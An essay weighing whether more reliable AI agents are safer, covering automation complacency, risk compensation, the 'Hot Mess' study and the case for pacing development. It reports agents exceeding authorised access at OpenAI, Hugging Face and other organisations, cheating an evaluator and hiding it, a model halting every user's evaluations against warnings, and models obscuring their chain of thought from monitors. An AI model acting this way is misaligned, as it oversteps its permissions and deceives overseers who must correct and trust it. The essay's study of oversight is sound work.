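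The remaining reply, holism, is that other things matter besides the first failure. A bad failure might teach people enough to prevent others, AI's benefits might outweigh even a disaster, or a final catastrophe might be coming anyway, in which case people should prevent the smaller ones before it. The philosophers respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is also a bad idea on the next. They consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. And AI that seems safe could attract more funding, which would bring the final catastrophe sooner.

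A reader of Cappelen and colleagues noticed that their argument leaves out an important safety measure, the pause that many people now want. A pause can postpone a failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime, so the premise about safety measures doesn't hold for it. The philosophers allow for this, since they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. For someone who accepts the premises, then, the argument supports slowing capability more than it supports abandoning safety work.

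### Chalk or handholds?

Greater reliability is more likely than most safety research to lead people to take bigger risks with AI. It lets an agent carry out longer tasks, and people give more important work to a system that seldom fails. Anthropic made a similar point when it called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and probably its riskiest in terms of alignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts the company's comparison to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, who can't get them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

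But the climbing example has only one kind of failure, and an AI system has at least two. It can botch a task that people want done, or succeed at something they don't want. Reliability makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Where botched tasks are the main danger, the argument holds only if reliability makes accidents worse faster than it makes them rarer. In aviation, accidents became rarer faster than they became worse. Cappelen and colleagues allow that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but accept the general view that the benefits of air travel far outweigh this. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a target that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model for AI.

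The philosophers also discuss handles fixed to the rock. Handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls. The philosophers concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea. Some parts of reliability work like the handles, particularly limits on how much damage a mistake can do.

### When unreliability does the damage

Unreliability also causes harm directly, and more capable systems can cause bigger accidents. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation running on a shared server. The model stopped all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. A less capable agent might not have been able to stop any of them.

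Several parts of reliability, including consistency, calibration and limits on the damage from failures, are themselves safety properties. If an agent behaves consistently, tests before release better predict how it will behave afterwards. Keeping agents erratic would lose these benefits and leave hospitals and power companies with worse software while they waited for protection against a rarer danger.

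People have disagreed for years about whether improvements in reliability count as capability or safety. The blog post *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?* (2023) rejects the choice, arguing that developers should build safety into increasingly capable systems. According to *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On that view, a developer could make a model much more powerful in practice by making it more coherent, without teaching it anything new.

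Anthropic has in effect treated reliability as both a risk and a benefit to safety. It found Mythos Preview's limited reliability reassuring, but when it released Claude Opus 4.8, it listed a large drop in reckless and destructive actions among the improvements in alignment. These positions are compatible because people benefit when an agent reliably avoids destructive actions, but not when it reliably completes a plan to deceive them.

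### A hot mess or a wrong goal?

Greater reliability looks like a cure if capable AI systems fail mostly through incoherent behaviour, but if they fail by pursuing a wrong goal, it could make them better at pursuing it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

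They divided each model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The team calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

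They gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions also call for longer reasoning, which could explain part of the pattern, so the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more erratic, although about as accurate.

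Model size had mixed effects on consistency. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, errors seemed to become less consistent as the models grew, but the trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, they got better at aiming for the lowest point faster than they got better at moving towards it consistently.

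Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

The conclusion drew criticism for going too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a share of error is a poor measure of danger. A model that almost never errs could still score close to 1 for incoherence if its few mistakes varied, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that a small model in the surface experiment misses its target because it lacks ability, which is little evidence about whether a very capable model would pursue a harmful target. A reply from the paper's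 side accepted that the word "coherence" was confusing and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised paper uses a narrower term and reports that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

The finding about long tasks holds despite this criticism, at least for models from 2025, but it doesn't show that the remaining danger is small. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, and they worry that if developers trained a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias would come to dominate as the model improved. One of their experiments shows how that could happen. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers but bias did not change, so the answers became more reliable but kept the model's consistent errors.

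Different kinds of incoherent failure may need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of an earlier instruction, agents that never look for the information they need, and agents that have the information but act on wrong values. Its author expects lost instructions to explain most of the incoherence, and proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts to see whether the failure disappears. If that guess is right, developers could prevent many accidents by helping agents keep track of an aim over a long task, but this would also help a misaligned agent keep track of a harmful aim.

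### Where alignment makes the difference

A rough model shows how much depends on the aim. Let $r$ be the chance that an agent completes whatever it attempts, and $m$ the chance that it attempts something catastrophic. Let $A$ be the average harm when an ordinary task goes wrong, and $H$ the harm when a catastrophic attempt succeeds. The expected harm per task is

$$E = (1-m)(1-r)A + m\,r\,H.$$

Raising $r$ reduces this total only if $m$ is below roughly $A/H$. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary accident, more reliability reduces expected harm only when fewer than about one task in a million has a catastrophic aim. Safeguards that block 99 out of 100 otherwise successful attempts would raise that threshold to about one in 10,000. The model leaves out the value of the work and assumes reliability rises equally for harmless and harmful tasks.

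Testing can't easily confirm that $m$ is so low. A developer would need about three million independent trials with no catastrophic attempts to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only if the agent behaved in real use as it did in the trials.

Reliability adds most to the risk from an agent with a wrong aim when it helps the agent finish tasks, by completing long chains of steps, recovering from errors and working around obstacles. An agent that knows when it is likely to fail can honestly report its doubts, which tells people what to check. But a misaligned agent could use the same knowledge to act only when it expected to succeed, leaving few failed attempts for anyone to notice. Anthropic tested for a similar ability and found some evidence that Mythos Preview could not reliably pick good opportunities for covert action.

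Limits on the damage an agent can do reduce risk whatever its aim, provided they don't depend on its cooperation. For example, a spending cap enforced by a bank would have limited Operator's egg purchase. Risk also falls when an agent reliably stops on request or stays within authorised limits, but this requires its cooperation, so developers can't separate this kind of reliability from alignment.

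## Do people supervise AI less as it becomes more reliable?

Many limits on what an agent can do depend on a person noticing a mistake or refusing a request. Automation complacency is the habit of watching a machine less closely than it needs because it usually works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

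Both tendencies underlie the claim that a system is most dangerous when it is reliable enough for people to trust it but not reliable enough to justify that trust. *The valley of medium reliability* compares this to flood insurance. People on flood plains have it because their mortgage lenders require it, and people on mountaintops don't need it. The people most at risk are those who go without it because they live where a flood could happen but hasn't yet.

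### How fewer errors can mean more uncaught errors

Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 percent of its outputs, a person checks 90 percent of them, and every check catches the error. If $e$ is the error rate and $c$ the share of outputs the person checks, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

$$u = e(1-c) = 0.10 \times 0.10 = 1 \text{ percent}.$$

The agent then improves until it errs only 2 percent of the time. The person sees little go wrong and starts checking only 20 percent of outputs. Now $u = 0.02 \times 0.80$, or 1.6 percent. The agent makes a fifth as many errors, but more errors go uncaught than before.

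Further gains in reliability reverse this increase. If the person keeps checking 20 percent of outputs, uncaught errors fall back to 1 percent of outputs once the error rate reaches 1.25 percent. Below an error rate of 1 percent, the person could stop checking and still miss fewer errors than at the start. Both figures assume the amount of work stays the same. If the person still checks 20 percent but gives the agent five times as many tasks, the error rate has to fall to 0.25 percent before the number of uncaught errors returns to its original level.

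The example also depends heavily on the checks being good. If each check catches an error with probability $d$, the formula becomes $u = e(1-cd)$, and the better agent leaves more uncaught errors only if $d$ is above about 93 percent. More generally, a fivefold cut in the error rate can raise the share of outputs with uncaught errors only if people were catching more than 80 percent of errors beforehand, so the valley is a problem for people who supervise well at first and then stop.

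Checking less can also be sensible. If a check takes a dollar's worth of time and an uncaught error costs $50, checking saves money only while the error rate is above 2 percent. But people can make the wrong choice when they misjudge the error rate, or when the error harms someone else, such as a patient or a customer.

### Evidence from simulated cockpits

The classic experiments come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the instruments for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed.

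*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The computer caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25 percent) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next.

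In the 1993 paper, people whose computer alternated between high and low reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. The gap opened after about 20 minutes, and it disappeared when watching the instruments was the only task. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

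These results support the valley less strongly than their fame suggests. People watched the computer less well when its performance stayed the same than when it varied, but whether it caught 56 or 87.5 percent of faults made no significant difference. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real effect of the detection rate, and both rates are far below what people would expect of an AI agent they trusted with important work. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who wants agents to be consistent, since consistency seems to have made people less watchful here.

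Researchers later pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a job the machine does. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The harm was most likely to appear when machines went from analysing information to choosing what to do, which is roughly the step from a chatbot to an agent. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work.

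Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency among both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

### People checking AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

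The team had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users about when they stop paying attention. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, much like the divided attention that produced complacency in the cockpit experiments.

Clearer displays may not make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People also have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted a model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

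The largest test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

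Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most programmers. That might explain the low average, but it doesn't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

If real checks are nearly that poor, the valley in the earlier example disappears. With $d$ at 13.6 percent, the agent with a 10 percent error rate leaves uncaught errors in 8.8 percent of outputs, compared with just under 2 percent for the agent with a 2 percent error rate. Greater reliability then clearly helps on each task, because there was little supervision to lose.

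### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with every action automatically approved in about 20 percent of sessions. By about their 750th session, users did this more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

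Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but an agent that never waits for approval also gives people more occasions to interrupt it. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes, and they compare users with different amounts of experience rather than agents with different reliability.

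The company's internal figures are more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have stepped in less simply because they had less to correct.

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that people still pay attention when they have a real decision to make.

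*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review the agents' actions less closely, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. For most types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

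### When people use safety to take more risk

People may also respond to a safer system by using it for more dangerous things, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of driving and other activities found little or no such effect.

Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* sets out a simple model of how it could work in AI. People outside an AI company do an amount of safety work $S$. The company then chooses $C$, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

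$$P = e^{-C/S}.$$

The company counts a catastrophe as worth 0 and survival as worth $C + k$, where $k$ is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore picks the $C$ that maximises $e^{-C/S}(C+k)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $C = S - k$, and the chance of survival becomes

$$P = e^{-(1-k/S)}.$$

If $k$ is zero, the probability of survival is $e^{-1}$, about 37 percent, however much safety work people do, because the company offsets the whole gain by pushing further. If $k$ is positive, as Trammell thinks is more typical, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work helps only if the company considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

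The table shows what happens when $k = 1$. The last column adds the condition that the company gains nothing from raising $C$ above 3, so it stops there.

| Safety work $S$ | $C$ the company chooses without a limit | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if $C$ stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 61 percent | 61 percent |
| 4 | 3 | 47 percent | 47 percent |
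| 10 | 9 | 41 percent | 74 percent |
| 40 | 39 | 38 percent | 93 percent |

In the first row, the technology is so dangerous that the company does not use it. Safety work then makes it worth using, and the risk rises. Trammell gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying more recklessly.

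Whether the gain cancels out therefore depends on how much companies are holding back for safety. A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI companies weren't holding back much, which would leave them little restraint to relax. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected companies to hold back more in the future. By 2026 this had begun to happen, for example when Anthropic held back Mythos and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A company that stops because its systems are unsafe will probably start again when they seem safer.

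Something similar happens on a small scale with Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic promotes partly because it makes it more practical to leave an agent working for hours. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those using the check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. That is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the check may not explain the difference. A rate per flagged session also doesn't show whether total harm falls when people run more and longer sessions.

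### Remedies other than slowing reliability

Holding reliability down would help only if frequent errors kept people alert. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands were using a 2026 agent that was far from perfect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. But visible failures do seem to bring people's attention back. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

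Planted errors could provide that jolt without the damage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals that are materially wrong and blocking the actions before they can take effect. If reviewers approve these proposals, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. A reviewer whose agent errs once in 1,000 outputs also has little reason to look hard, and planting errors in one of every 20 outputs gives the reviewer something to find. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those.

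Sampled audits fix the share of work to check in advance, so the amount of checking doesn't depend on how anyone feels. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week with a 2 percent error rate, an auditor who checks 50 at random will find about one of the 20 errors, so the audit prevents little harm directly. But if the error rate jumped to 10 percent, the sample would contain about five errors, and somebody could investigate. Audits are poor protection against rare disasters, because an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear in that sample about once every four years.

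Audits also need auditors who understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. AI reviewers could take on some of the checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs for planted defects. When it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the defects and chose the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance.

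An agent that flags its own doubts can help people choose which outputs to check. Suppose 10 percent of its outputs contain errors, and it flags a fifth of all outputs, including 60 percent of the faulty ones. A person who checks only the flagged outputs and catches every error in them leaves errors in 4 percent of all outputs, whereas checking a random fifth would leave errors in 8 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. However, the Princeton tests found that several leading agents' confidence barely separates their successes from their failures, and unreliable flags may make people too relaxed about unflagged outputs.

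The closest alternative to slowing reliability gains is to grant autonomy in stages. An agent starts under close supervision and gets more freedom for a type of task as evidence builds up that it does that task reliably. About 300 independent tasks without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but the results have to be checked. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes a coding agent whose autonomy adapts to how its user responds, with stricter oversight for some files and actions. If users approve requests by reflex, such an agent could gain more freedom without evidence that it is reliable.

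Stages can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the responses about what would justify more autonomy asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, and not just more reliable. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If agents could reliably identify those actions, people could approve only those, about one action in 125, which would tire them far less than approving every action.

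Giving an agent more freedom in stages, unlike slowing gains in reliability, lets people use the better agent immediately. But it works only if people keep to the stages. A quarter of Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, which suggests that many people won't keep to them unless an employer, a developer or a regulator makes them.

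## Why might safety work need more time?

Audits, automated checks and staged autonomy all take time to build and test, and a new generation of models can make the results out of date. The case for pacing starts from that problem and runs in four steps:

1. AI is improving faster because AI systems now help to build their successors.
2. Safety research and the institutions that oversee AI are not speeding up by as much.
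3. People would use extra time to reduce the danger.
4. The reduction in danger would be worth the cost of the delay.

Reliability matters from the start, because an agent that helps to build new models has to finish long research tasks without constant correction. Someone could accept that AI is advancing faster than safety work and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect companies to waste the extra time.

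The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that in some realistic scenarios, people lose control of AI unless developers hold back long enough for alignment research to catch up. Its argument depends on such scenarios being realistic, so it asks readers who find them silly only what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds.

### Amodei's change of mind

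In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei names two developments that persuaded him to support slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thinks recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he fears it for the same reason as the other signers of the July statement.

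The other development was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that are more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

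Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. He believes this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would give developers time to align and safeguard each model, outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so, and the public more time to debate how to use the technology.

In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced further than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and concluded that interpretability research had to move fast. By September 2026, he no longer thought faster safety research would be enough.

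Experiments on deception need a model that can deceive, so the bacteria comparison fits them well. It applies less to the shared rules and outside auditing that the 2023 letter called for, because companies and governments could have started on those with the models they had.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

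That delay of about two months is probably the best argument for pacing in this episode. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by nearly half in two months, so by the time engineers understand what one set of agents did, they may be training noticeably stronger ones. A slower pace would have limited how much the agents improved during the delay, though it would not have helped anyone understand the traffic sooner. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

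The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel was pointing out a lack of evidence, a more modest claim than Amodei's botnet forecast and easier to defend.

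Amodei's forecast assumes that agents become much more capable while their alignment stays about the same. OpenAI's chief scientist gives some reason to doubt that alignment will stay the same. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also points out that the agents in the incident obeyed one limit from their training, a ban on manipulating people to gain access, while taking other actions that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Alignment training can evidently work in the situations it covers but fail in similar ones.

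Other companies had milder versions of the same problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI published its first detailed measurements of how AI is speeding up its research on the same day as Pachocki's essay. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, contrasted the company's account of faster research with its chief scientist's hope that the industry would slow down.

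OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

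OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these numbers. Running time measures effort, not results. The company's supply of compute also grew, which may account for some of the extra experiments. A failure at any stage of the research can hold up everything else, and as agents take over the easier stages, researchers will spend more of their time on the ones agents can't do. Agents still did very little high-level planning. Of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention.

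OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development".

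According to Anthropic's measurements, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. The share was below 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which adds that Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

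Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated each kind of work. A company's own model may judge its contribution generously. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

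A simple formula shows why these measures can rise much faster than progress does. If AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor of $s$, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would at most double in speed. If AI makes 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. The last few kinds of task that agents can't do reliably therefore slow research a great deal, and improvements on those tasks could speed it up abruptly.

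It also matters which tasks those are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. In a discussion that Thomas Kwa of METR started about Anthropic's figures, one participant said AI helped them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

METR examined evidence inside Anthropic, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam, who reads the assessment as finding that Claude is accelerating AI progress, calls the redactions irresponsible. He is sceptical of the larger story of acceleration because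 the length of tasks that agents could reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts imply.

AI progress had also sped up before agents were doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. New training methods can evidently speed up progress suddenly, even when AI isn't leading the research.

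So the companies' figures are strong evidence that AI has increased research activity, but weak evidence of how much faster models improve as a result. If models are improving too fast for safety work to keep up, researchers need more time whether AI agents or people are responsible for the speed. But the need seems so urgent because of the fear that AI progress will accelerate itself, and that fear does depend on how much of the work AI is doing.

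### Is safety work falling behind?

None of these figures measures how quickly safety research is improving. Anthropic has published how it splits its compute between AI development and safety research, but warns that safety work usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the split is a poor guide to how much effort goes into each. Most of the evidence comes from safety researchers and the condition of their tools.

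One of those tools is becoming less reliable. To check its alignment methods, OpenAI has mainly counted on reading a reasoning model's written working, called its chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish that text in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

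The case for pacing is stronger when a tool gets worse as models get better than when research is merely slow, because researchers can see less in each new model than they could in the last one. Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, and OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. Researchers could use extra time to finish such replacements before developers need them.

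Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment methods for weaknesses at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. People also have limited time to check the work of AI agents. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 reach a person. Most of the flags may be harmless, but people depend on AI to pick the right ones for them to read.

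Governments are slower still. In another essay, Amodei compares AI meeting politics to the hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. The comparison supports pacing AI development now, but it also weakens his case against having started in 2023, since slow institutions gain most from an early start.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether checking keeps up. Each laboratory would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building times fell while checking times did not, outsiders could see that checking was falling behind without access to secret research.

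### More time at each level of capability

Many governments and companies believe they should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that such a race is in nobody's interest, partly because it would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. A slower pace would give researchers more time to study models at each level of capability before stronger models replace those.

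Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months, and researchers need six months to find a failure, work out its cause and test a fix. The fix is ready two months after the next generation arrives, and may not work on the new models. If generations last a year, researchers finish with six months to spare and can build the fix into the next model's training. Hiring more people helps only up to a point, because researchers have to find a failure before they can test a fix for it.

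The main objection to slowing down is that safety research needs stronger models too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons. Findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. Capable systems could also do alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI also slows alignment research.

The objection has some historical support. Pachocki says OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with broader AI progress. Researchers could read a model's chain of thought only once reasoning models existed. He also doubts that anyone will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training into new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

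But a slowdown only delays stronger models, and researchers know more by the time they reach each level. Safety depends much more on how much they know when AI becomes dangerous than on the date when that happens. The objection is stronger against a long pause at one level, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the existing models. They would probably learn more from shorter waits at several levels.

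Developers can also slow capability research without taking AI away from safety researchers. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait, for example, applies only to capability research. But capability research is hard to separate from safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is an alignment method that was also key to making early AI assistants useful.

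Calendar time does matter when the danger comes from someone else's AI. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If a rival developer's agents attack a hospital next year, the hospital gains little from a developer that understands its own models perfectly but has no way to protect it. He still concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants developers to combine slower progress with AI-assisted safety research.

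### Would the time go to safety?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is a small example of what a company does when it has to slow down. On 20 July it shut down part of its training infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the compute used by its Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

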